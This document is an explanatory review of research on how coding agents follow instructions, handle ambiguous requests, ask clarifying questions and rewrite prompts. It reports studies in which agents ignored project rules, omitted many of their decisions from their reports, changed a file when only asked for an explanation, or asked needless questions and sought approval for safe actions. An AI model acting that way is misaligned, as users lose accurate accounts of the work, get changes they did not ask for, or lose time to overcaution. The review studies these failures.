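Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied instruction files that developers had written for their own projects. They generated small programs to test whether agents' commits (saved sets of changes) followed individual instructions, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time.

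Very few of the instructions scored near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. This split is partly due to limited data, because about a quarter of the instructions had just one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among those with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

The checking programs probably make the split look larger than it is. One of the researchers reviewed 94 of them and found that only 71.3% correctly tested the intended behavior. A common mistake was to treat an example in the file as the rule itself, for instance by requiring one particular filename. A program with that mistake would fail nearly every commit, so agents may have followed some of the instructions they were recorded as never following. Other errors overstate compliance, because many of the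 programs report it whenever they find nothing to check. Unlike McMillan, Voria and colleagues had no sessions without the instructions for comparison, so agents might have complied with some of them anyway.

Agents seem to follow many instructions either consistently or not at all. A developer who sees an agent ignore a rule in several commits should rewrite the rule or enforce it with an automatic check, rather than hope the agent will follow it next time.

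### Why passing tests can hide the problem

Developers often judge an agent's code by running tests, which are short programs that compare actual results with expected ones. Tests catch many kinds of bug, but they can miss broken rules and misread requests.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The project's guidelines require contributors to test for true or false with the function assertIs, which accepts only the exact value. An agent used assertTrue, which also accepts other values that Python treats as true, such as the number 1. Its change passed all the tests, because none of them checks which function a contributor uses.

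The researchers turned 823 written rules from 12 open-source projects into automatic checks, then had agents fix 500 known bugs. Between 75% and 94% of the fixes passed the tests, depending on the model and agent program, but the agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. In the runs that passed, about half of the violations were in how the agents worked, such as committing without running the test suite, so even a careful reader of the final code would have missed them.

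The 43.1% includes both rules that agents disregarded and rules they never read. The prompt gave the location of the guidelines and told the agents to look there first, but they tried to in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the text in only 12.6%. When Dang and colleagues put the rules in a local file, the agents nearly always opened it, and violations fell to about 34%. The share of fixes that passed the tests hardly changed. *SWE-chat* and the other log studies don't allow this comparison because they don't include a standard set of tests. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents that produced more working code didn't consistently comply better with a project's norms.

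A misreading also survives testing if no test distinguishes the two readings, as when a developer tests the customer-list program only on Ann, Ann, Bob. A test that checks whether a second batch of items loads could pass with either infinite scroll or page buttons. A project's existing tests are especially weak at catching misreadings because they predate the request for the new feature.

How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on how often the wrong reading would also pass:

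odds of the right reading after a pass = odds before × (chance that the right reading passes ÷ chance that the wrong one passes)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent understood the request. If code based on the right reading passes the tests 95% of the time and code based on the wrong one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 81%. If the tests include a case that separates the two readings, so that code based on the wrong one passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 97%.

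Having the agent write the tests doesn't solve this, because it will probably base them on the same reading as the code. In one episode that Tang and colleagues collected, a developer asked for more tests of a function that adjusts years. The agent wrote one that expected 1961, but the existing function returned 1936, and the failed test exposed the agent's mistake. If the agent had also written the function, both would probably have used 1961 and the test would have passed. Sampling more programs may not help either, since they can all be based on the same reading. The expected result has to come from someone who knows what the user wants, such as a developer who writes down what the program should return for Ann, ann, Bob.

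## Taking the words literally, assuming or asking

If the expected result has to come from someone who knows what the user wants, it's usually easiest to get it before the work starts. A model that finds a gap in a request can ask about it, but it can also take the words literally or assume what the user probably meant.

Suppose a prompt gives the list "Ann, ann, Bob" and tells the model to remove duplicates. A literal model compares the entries exactly as written and keeps all three. A model that makes assumptions might infer that these are customers and return "Ann, Bob". A third model might ask the user whether "Ann" and "ann" are the same person.

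A literal model is predictable, so users can learn to write for it, but they have to foresee every case. Literal reading also fails when the request leaves out something the model needs to know, such as which spelling to keep. A correct assumption takes none of the user's time, but the user may not discover a wrong one until much later. A question takes up the user's time even when the model would have guessed correctly.

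A badly chosen question takes up even more turns. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user wanted code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the ID, and took three turns to get to the sorting order.

### When a question is worth its cost

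A simple rule is to ask when

p × R > q

where *p* is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *R* is the cost of discovering the mistake and redoing the work, and *q* is the cost of the question. A literal reading is also a guess about what the user wants, so the same rule applies to it.

Suppose four in five users who send the request about customer names want the program to ignore capitals, so the chance *p* that this guess is wrong is 0.2. If a wrong guess wastes 15 minutes of the user's time (*R*), guessing wastes 3 minutes on average. A question takes only one minute to read and answer (*q*), so the model should ask. If 19 in 20 users want capitals ignored, guessing wastes only 45 seconds on average, and the model should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is *p* = *q*/*R*, or about 7% here.

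The other two quantities can vary far more than this. If the program merges accounts in a live database and separating two people's accounts again takes five hours, a question is worthwhile even if the chance of a wrong guess is only 0.4%. But if the agent is working overnight, a question could delay the work by eight hours. The agent would do better to write the program using its best guess, test it on a copy of the database, and leave the live database alone until the user is back.

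The rule assumes that the user can answer. If only a fraction *a* of questions get a useful answer, the left side becomes a × p × R.

### Asking when programs disagree

A model has to estimate *p*, and one way is to sample several programs and check whether they disagree. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, and later tools adopted it.

A model writes test inputs, and the tool creates more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several programs for the same request, and the tool runs them all on these inputs. If the outputs match, the tool treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output and shows the model one program from each group. The model works out what in the request could explain the difference and writes questions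 about it. The tool adds the user's answers to the original description, and the model writes the final program from the expanded description.

On 427 short Python problems from MBPP, the tool flagged 140 as unclear and produced an average of 2.85 questions for each. Ten people with programming experience answered them, and GPT-4's pass rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. That is about 42 more correct programs for about 400 questions, or one for every nine or ten.

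The participants also received the benchmark's test cases, so they could look up the expected results. Mu and colleagues gave the same tests to a language model playing the user, and its answers raised the pass rate almost as much, to 78.69%. Some of these answers may have included details from the tests that a real user wouldn't have thought to mention. The method also can't detect an unclear request if the model interprets it the same way every time.

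### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested agents on larger tasks. They started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, which people had already checked for missing information. They then told GPT-4o to summarize each one too vaguely for an agent to solve. On average, the summaries kept only about 18% of the original words.

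The agents worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue, related comments from developers and the paths of the files that needed changing. It was supposed to tell the agent if it didn't have the information the agent asked for. In one case, the only information in the summary was that a method failed on a certain kind of input. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method, and the simulated user named it.

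Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. The largest improvement over working from the summary alone was 74%. But the prompt told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask, so the results show how well agents use answers, not whether they notice that details are missing.

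To test whether agents notice, the researchers gave them either the full issue or the summary and let them choose whether to ask questions. In the neutral prompt, the researchers told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong prompt, that success depended on having every detail. The table shows how often, in percent, agents asked unnecessary questions about a full issue and how often they failed to ask about a summary.

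| Model | Unnecessary, neutral | Missed, neutral | Unnecessary, strong | Missed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 66 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both measures, and only with the strong prompt. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything but made Deepseek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the better models at programming in the study.

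Some of the misses may have been reasonable. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalizes an agent that explores the code before asking. When questions were compulsory, the Claude Sonnet models often explored first, then asked only what they couldn't find out for themselves. But the summaries were vaguer than most real unclear issues, which tend to include error messages or bits of code, so gaps in real issues are probably harder to notice.

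An agent may do better if a separate agent decides when to ask. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similarly incomplete issues. The two agents solved 69.40% of the issues, compared with 61.20% for one agent doing both jobs. They asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

### Finding the right question

A model can notice that a request is unclear and still ask about the wrong thing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 419 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem, and for each deletion they wrote the question a model should ask and its answer.

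At each step, the model either asks one question or writes the program, with at most six rounds. GPT-4o checks whether the question matches one on the list. If it does, the model gets the stored answer. If not, it gets a reply that the point it asked about isn't ambiguous.

The main score, TKQR, rewards models for asking the listed questions early:

TKQR = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ the highest possible value of this sum

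Here hᵢ is 1 if question *i* matches a new item on the list, and 0 otherwise. If a problem has two missing details, a model that asks one irrelevant question and then both of the right ones gets (0.63 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.69.

The score is flawed because its highest possible value counts only as many questions as the model asked. A model that asks one of the two right questions and then stops scores a perfect 1, even though it never found the other gap.

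Even so, the scores were low. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with 0.30, GPT-5 scored 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12. On problems with two gaps, the best model found both only 8% of the time. The problems averaged about 1.65 gaps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 with thinking on. Models rarely asked how to break ties or in what order to process updates. After these conversations, pass rates were still 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with the complete descriptions.

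In two of the three failures the paper prints as examples, though, the text left after the deletion was enough to solve the problem. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The annotators deleted a sentence guaranteeing that there is always a card to remove, but this follows from the numbers. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the description. In the other problem, the annotators deleted a sample answer, but the request still asked for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same backwards), and the model returned a longer one. The model shouldn't have needed to ask a question in either case, so if many of the problems are like these, some of the low scores reflect models that were right not to ask.

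### Checking whether the answer would matter

Much the same team then built a tool to choose better questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, point out that programs can give different outputs because one has a bug, even if the request is clear. In that case, ClarifyGPT would ask an unnecessary question.

CONTRA instead starts by having a model list many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each. The model discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. The tool runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. If at least two of the three programs for an answer produce the same output on an input, the tool treats that output as settled for that answer. It keeps the question if the settled outputs for the two answers differ on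 any input. The model then considers the user's earlier replies and either picks the most useful remaining question or stops.

For the customer list, asking whether capitals matter would pass this test, because one group of programs would return "Ann, Bob" and the other would return "Ann, ann, Bob". Asking which kind of loop to use would fail, because the output would be the same either way.

The researchers tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench, along with 80 complete descriptions on which any question counts as unnecessary. Precision is the share of questions that matched the list, recall is the share of listed questions the model asked, and F1 combines them:

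F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages in percent for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides by itself | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

CONTRA had the best F1 with all four models. ClarifyGPT found more of the gaps than a model alone, but about five in six of its questions were not on the list.

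The better questions hardly improved the programs. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 36.7% of the listed questions, up from 15.1%, but its pass rate rose only from 62.50% to 64.63%. ClarifyGPT, with far more unnecessary questions, reached 64.02%, a difference of two or three problems. GPT-5.5 probably guessed many of the missing details correctly, so *p* was low. CONTRA checks that a wrong guess would change the program's behavior, but it doesn't estimate how likely a wrong guess is or how much harm it would do. In this test, its main benefit over ClarifyGPT was fewer interruptions.

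### Which missing information matters most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to find out which gaps do the most harm. They used GPT-5 to remove different kinds of information from SWE-Bench Verified issues, then had an agent attempt 700 of the edited issues without asking questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They then trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information that remained, and calculated how much each kind contributed. Error information, such as the exact crash message, contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to make the fix (0.098) and the expected behavior (0.057). A crash message often includes the file and line where the program failed, which would explain why it is useful to an agent. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative.

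The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most. This is doubtful because its table and text disagree. In the table, error information was missing from 65% of unclear issues and expected behavior from 33%, but the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful kind and the kind people most often omit.

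The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions. Training rewarded specific questions that the issue didn't already answer, that the user could answer, and that asked for the more valuable kinds of information. GPT-5 played the user and had access to the full issue. The table shows results on 250 issues, all attempted by the same coding agent.

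| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It needed about 21 questions for each additional issue solved, compared with about 39 for GPT-5. If each question takes a minute to answer, using CLARITI saves time when the fix would otherwise take a developer an hour, but not when it would take ten minutes.

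Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, and nearly the same share of GPT-5's, had an answer in the full issue. If a question about the customer list had the same chance of getting a useful answer, it would save 1.1 minutes on average instead of 3, barely more than the minute it takes. The better questions were about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, rather than how the software worked internally.

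When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell sharply to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the prompt. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because about 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions still raised success to 29.6%.

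### What a simulated user leaves out

In most of these experiments, a language model that had been given the answer played the user. It replied at once and no person was interrupted, so the experiments effectively set *q* to zero. They can count questions, but they can't measure how long a developer takes to return to other work after answering one, or how many questions people will tolerate before they stop using the tool.

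A simulated user also answers from a finished description. Real users may not know whether capitals matter until they see the output, and some will answer "whatever you think is best". They can also misread the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones.

The simulated user can also be less helpful than a person. In ClarifyCodeBench, if a model asks a sensible question that the annotators hadn't thought of, the simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity, whereas a real user would probably answer the question.

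Studies with people are rare, and they haven't filled this gap. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to ask about vague programming requests, and had students compare its questions with those of the untrained version. The students preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases. In a separate comparison, they preferred the precision and focus of the final answers in 82% of cases. But they were rating written examples, not doing their own work. Similarly, the people who answered ClarifyGPT's questions had signed up to do so.

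### How model makers have moved the default

Model developers choose a balance between taking words literally, assuming and asking during training, and their customer guides describe how to adjust it. The guides don't report how often a model asks for clarification or how often it guesses wrong, so they are evidence only of what the companies noticed and wanted.

In 2025, Anthropic described its Claude 4 models as following instructions more precisely than earlier ones. Customers who liked how the older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it.

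OpenAI's *Model guidance* similarly describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". A sample prompt in the guide still tells the model to make reasonable assumptions when information is missing, and to ask only when that information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". This is close to the rule above, although it leaves out the burden of asking.

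OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says the model is better at working out the user's underlying goal and how much work they expect, so developers often don't need to spell out each step. They should still tell it when to ask about an important ambiguity. OpenAI also warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.

GPT-6 Astra asks questions more readily, so it can stop when the user expected it to carry on. To prevent this, OpenAI suggests prompting the model to finish all the work it already has permission to do before it asks, so that the user can approve a concrete result. OpenAI also suggests prompting it to treat phrases such as "can you" as instructions to act.

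OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a related habit in GPT-6.2 Astra, which may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree when it isn't clear what the user wants. The sample prompts for both models encourage them to act, so OpenAI apparently expects unnecessary pauses to bother developers more than wrong guesses.

But a model can also act too readily. In one episode that Tang and colleagues collected, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape and the agent changed the format. The GPT-5.6 guide has a sample rule that would cover this case. If the user asks for an explanation, the model should report what it finds and change nothing.

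Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises users to give the reason for a request. The reason can make a wrong guess less likely without the model having to ask a question. If the user writes, "I'm sending each customer one letter, so remove duplicates from this list," the model can infer that differences in capitalization don't matter, and may also infer that two different people called Ann should each get a letter.

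Anthropic's advice on when a model should ask questions depends on whether the user is there. For unattended work, Anthropic offers a sample prompt telling the model that a question will block the task, so it should go ahead with reversible steps and stop only for something the user alone can provide. For a hard new task, Anthropic recommends in the same guide having the model define the scope and ask clarifying questions before it starts. The two recommendations are consistent, because a question delays the work much less while the user is still there to answer it.

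Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests a "blind spot pass", in which the model looks for things the user doesn't know to ask about. It also recommends having the model interview the user before the work begins. The Decoder reports that the Anthropic developer who described these techniques has Claude ask one question at a time, prioritizing questions whose answers would change the software's overall structure. Mistakes in that structure usually take the most work to fix later.

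### Stating the assumption and continuing

A model can also make an assumption, tell the user about it, and keep working. For the customer list, it could return "Ann, Bob" with a note that it ignored capitalization when comparing names.

The average cost is then

s + p × r

where *s* is the time the user takes to read the note and *r* is the cost of fixing a wrong guess that the user catches right away. If the note takes 12 seconds to read and an early fix takes 3 minutes, the average is 0.8 minutes when *p* is 0.2. That is less than the one-minute question and far less than the 3 minutes for a silent guess. But if the user reads only half of such notes carefully, and the other half of the mistakes cost the full 15 minutes, the average rises to 2 minutes, and a question would be better.

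Making an assumption and stating it works best for choices that are easy to reverse. In its sample prompt for GPT-6.2, OpenAI tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Stating an assumption is much less useful after the agent has deleted the wrong accounts. Developers can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for asking a question without stopping. The model continues with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, which reduces the delay, but the question still interrupts the user.

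A model can report only the assumptions it detects. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA for Claude Code that reviews the agent's decisions after the agent finishes a task. One part extracts decisions from the agent's report, and another looks for more by comparing the request with the changed code. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the tool listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44.3%) were missing from the agent's report.

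The agent's own notes also rarely gave users enough to act on. Without the tool, only 2.9% of the decisions in the agent's final replies came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have chosen instead. With the tool, this rose to 46.3%. The same Claude model wrote the code and judged the reports, and the study didn't test whether developers read the notes or caught more mistakes because of them.

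In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library that fetches web pages. The agent reported that Brotli now worked when available. The tool then listed five decisions, including one to accept every format that another package supported instead of adding only Brotli. It also flagged that the library still allowed versions of that package too old for Brotli. The coding took 40 seconds, and the list added another 90 to the user's wait.

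## Rewriting the request before the model starts work

Clarifying questions and notes about assumptions take up the user's time. Rewriting avoids this by having a model, often the same one that will do the work, make the request clearer first.

A rewriter can copy in facts from earlier in the conversation, replace "do the same for the suppliers" with the full instruction, state its assumptions, and add an example of input and output. But it can't recover intent that is missing from its input. A user working on letters and a user working on login names could send identical requests but need different capitalization, so any one choice the rewriter makes will be wrong for one of them.

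It can do better if the user mentioned the letters earlier in the conversation. A good rewrite would then be:

> Remove duplicates from this list of customer names: Ann, ann, Bob. Use only Python's standard library. The user is sending each customer a letter, so treat names that differ only in capitals as the same. Assume the user wants to keep the first spelling and the original order. For example, "Ann, ann, Bob" becomes "Ann, Bob".

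A bad one might be:

> Write robust, efficient Python code that cleans a customer list by removing all identical strings and sorting the result. Use the most suitable library.

The bad rewrite sounds more professional than the original, but it misinterprets the request, adds a sorting step the user didn't ask for and omits the library rule. If the user never mentioned letters, the best rewrite would state that the request doesn't specify how to treat capitals.

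### Rewriting real chat prompts

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested rewriting on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They selected prompts that came just before a message in which the user seemed dissatisfied. The rewriter received each prompt and the conversation up to that point. It first judged whether the prompt needed no changes, some changes or a heavy rewrite. If changes were needed, it listed what to improve, wrote a new version and listed any assumptions it had added.

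A chatbot then answered the new prompt, and GPT-4o compared this answer with the original one on a five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of new answers that were better or worse.

| Rewriter | Chatbot | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6 | 19.1 |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6 | 56.7 |
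| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 63.1 |

The 80% in the first row probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. The original answers came from whatever version of ChatGPT the user had at the time, and the sample contains only answers that users seemed to dislike. GPT-4o might often have beaten them with the original prompt too, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Replacing a small chatbot with GPT-4o, while keeping the same rewriter, raised the win rate by 22 to 24 points. The win rate also varied by about 21 points between rewriters when GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

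Rewrites worked better in longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini's win rate was 68.2% in conversations with fewer than five turns and 81.2% in longer ones, which is consistent with the rewriter using what the user had already said.

Five of the researchers also reviewed 100 of the rewrites and found added assumptions in 74. They considered the assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases, but plausibility was not clearly linked to whether the new answer was better. Rewrites that led to worse answers had assumed, for example, that a user had Excel 2016 or wanted results in a pandas table. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation, a model should ask a question instead of guessing.

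### μFiX: testing the model's explanation

Programming requests often include example inputs and outputs, which a tool can use to check a model's interpretation before relying on it. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023; conference version 2025) introduces μFiX, a method based on this idea.

One of their test problems asks for the sum of a number's digits, written in binary. For 1000, the digits add up to 1, so the answer is 1. A model that instead converts 1000 to binary and then adds the digits would get 6. μFiX tries to catch such errors in five steps:

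1. The model explains how the input in each example leads to the expected output.
2. The tool hides the expected output and has the model work it out from the explanation. Without this step, a model could attach the right answer to a wrong explanation.
3. If the result is wrong, the model writes a new explanation.
4. The model writes a program from the request and the explanation, and the tool runs it on the examples.
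5. If the program fails, the model describes what its code does, compares this description with the explanation, and rewords the explanation to close the gap.

By default, the model gets one chance to correct the explanation in step 3 and one in step 5. With GPT-3.5, the pass rate rose from 73.8% to 90.2% on HumanEval and from 16.3% to 35.7% on 300 harder problems from the APPS benchmark. Without the check and correction in steps 2 and 3, the HumanEval pass rate was 81.1%. μFiX took about four times as long as a plain request and used about 12 times as many tokens.

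The paper's headline figure, a 35.62% average improvement over the best competing method, is less informative because it is relative and some of the starting scores were very low. On one version of APPS, for instance, a small DeepSeek model went from 1.67% to 5.00%, or from 5 problems to 15.

GPT-3.5 scored higher on HumanEval with more examples per problem: 82.3% with one, 85.4% with two and 90.2% with all of them. But it also scored 86.0% when a model wrote three examples. Those examples contain no information about the user's intent beyond what is in the request, so part of μFiX's benefit must come from making the model work more carefully.

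That benefit had mostly disappeared by the next generation of models. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) tested μFiX with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder and found that it changed pass rates by between −0.5 and +1.1 percentage points.

### SpecFix: rewording until the programs agree

Jia and colleagues developed SpecFix, which changes the description itself. It samples 20 programs, groups them by their outputs as ClarifyGPT does, and calculates two measures:

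disagreement = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

example consistency = Σ pᵢ × (share of the examples that group *i* passes)

Here pᵢ is the share of programs in group *i*. Suppose the request about customer names includes an example in which "Ann, ann, Bob" becomes "Ann, Bob", and 14 of the 20 programs ignore capitals. Disagreement is then about 0.61 and example consistency is 0.7. If disagreement were 0 and consistency 1, SpecFix would not change the description.

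Otherwise, it chooses the largest group that passes every example, here the group of 14. If no group passes, it takes a program from the largest group and has a model fix that program. SpecFix then shows a model the chosen program alongside the rejected ones and asks for a small wording change that would lead to the chosen behavior, such as adding "ignoring capitals". It samples new programs to check whether the change worked, and repeats the process up to three times.

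When SpecFix rewrites a task description, an example in the description can outweigh the reading that most of the model's programs follow. One HumanEval task is to swap the case of all letters and replace the vowels. 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did both steps correctly, while the other 90% swapped the case of only the consonants. The example in the description showed that the 10% were right, so SpecFix reworded the description to make clear that the steps are separate, instead of fitting it to the majority's reading. All the new programs were correct.

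Without an example, the rewriting step can only follow the majority. It would tell the model to ignore capitals in the customer list even for the user with the login names. The new programs would be more consistent with each other, but no more likely to do what that user wants.

SpecFix raised the pass rate for all three models on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points. The paper reports an overall absolute increase of 4.3%, but its scores give an average gain of 3.6 points, and 4.3% is the relative gain. Most of the gain seems to come from matching the examples. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the relative improvement in pass rate was 0.9% from reducing disagreement alone, 4.2% from matching the examples alone, and 6.8% from doing both.

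Simply asking a model to find and resolve any ambiguity lowered the pass rate in all six tests. GPT-4o changed 82.5% of the MBPP+ descriptions when asked to do this. Asking this way is a poor substitute for checking what the programs do, but it is probably the method closest to what people mean when they ask a chatbot to "improve my prompt".

### How semantic collapse limits SpecFix

If every program follows the same wrong reading, there is no disagreement to reduce, but an example can still reveal the problem. One task in the paper is to delete "repeating" connections from a network, and all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept one copy of each. The example showed that every copy should be deleted, so their consistency with it was 0. SpecFix reworded the task as keeping only connections that appear exactly once, and the new programs were correct.

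(The published algorithm accepts a new description only if disagreement falls and consistency rises. Disagreement can't fall below zero, so that rule would reject this repair. The actual software presumably uses a looser one.)

Richter and Papadakis are therefore right that collapse undermines SpecFix when a request has no examples, but their criticism is too strong for requests with examples. Raising the sampling temperature helps only a little. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini gave ten matching wrong programs 15.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 10.3% at 1.0.

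### Specine: reconstructing the task from the code

Specine, the method in Tian and Chen (2026), *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, has one model write a program and another write tests without seeing that program. If the program passes these tests and any examples in the request, Specine returns it. If it fails, a model reads only the code and describes the task the code seems to solve, under fixed headings such as purpose, inputs and outputs.

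Another model compares this reconstruction with the original request and adds what seems to be missing. It chooses from ten kinds of additions, including definitions of key terms, output requirements, examples with explanations, and hints. The first model then writes a new program. Specine keeps the addition if the new program passes more of the supplied examples, and uses the model-written tests to break ties. The process continues for up to ten rounds.

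Suppose the program for the customer list keeps both Ann and ann. The reconstructed task might be to remove identical strings. That doesn't contradict "remove duplicates", so the comparison would reveal a misreading only if something else in the request, such as an example or a mention of the letters, ruled out that interpretation.

Tian and Chen tested Specine on five sets of competition problems with four models, all older or fairly small. Specine raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate on APPS from 33.7% to 56.3%, compared with 49.0% for the best competing method. When the researchers replaced the reconstruction with ordinary feedback from failed tests, the pass rate was 52.0%. When they removed the ten kinds of additions and just asked a model to align the request, it was 42.7%.

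Some of these gains probably don't come from correcting misreadings. Specine treats any failed test as a sign that the model misread the request, but on a hard problem the model may lack a suitable algorithm, and a hint can suggest one. In the example the paper follows round by round, a hint raised the share of hidden tests passed from 80% to 100%, but it may have helped the model solve the problem rather than understand it.

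The model-written tests are also unreliable, with only 60–73% correct on average, depending on the model and benchmark. If each of three tests independently has a two-thirds chance of being correct, a correct program will face at least one wrong test about 70% of the time, which could trigger a needless rewrite. Specine reduces this risk by giving priority to the supplied examples. Still, the researchers traced 23 of the 60 failures they examined to poor tests, 25 to the wrong additions and 12 to inaccurate reconstructions.

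### Where the information about intent comes from

| Method | When it changes something | How it chooses a reading | What it uses if there are no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| μFiX | The explanation or program doesn't fit an example | Examples | Model-written examples |
| SpecFix | Programs disagree or fail an example | Examples, then the largest group | The largest group |
| Specine | The program fails a test | Examples, then model-written tests | Model-written tests |

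An example from the user can rule out an interpretation that the prompt's wording allows. Agreement among programs and model-written tests can't do this reliably, because both tend to follow the model's most likely interpretation.

Even a real example may leave the request ambiguous. "Ann, ann, Bob becomes Ann, Bob" shows that capitals don't matter, but it doesn't show whether to keep the first spelling or the capitalized one, because "Ann" is both. Using "ann, Ann, Bob" as the input would settle this. One example that gives a different result under each likely reading is therefore more useful than several that give the same result under all of them.

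### When the rewrite changes the meaning

Researchers reviewed 100 rewrites of chat prompts for Sarkar and colleagues and judged that 74% clearly preserved the user's intent, 21% somewhat preserved it and 5% did worse. They couldn't ask the original users, so they judged intent only from the conversation. The rewrites that clearly preserved intent mostly reorganized or shortened the prompt. In programming conversations, the less faithful ones often made the request more specific or spelled out its goal. In writing conversations, the rewriter sometimes replaced a request for explicit content with a harmless one.

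In the 2024 study *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, people wrote prompts to reproduce a particular image, so everyone's goal was known. For some people using the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling them. They still did better than people using the older DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40–76%). GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. Extra detail might please someone who just wants an attractive picture, but it makes a specific picture harder to reproduce.

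SpecFix sometimes made results worse too, even though it checks its changes. Over three runs, about a third of the descriptions it changed led to a higher pass rate, about a tenth led to a lower one, and the rest made no difference.

A silent rewrite can also hide a gap in the user's request. If the rewriter adds "treat Ann and ann as the same name" as though the user had written it, the main model receives a clear instruction, so nothing prompts it to ask about capitals or report an assumption. If the rewriter marked the addition as an assumption and also passed on the original request, the main model could still question the addition.

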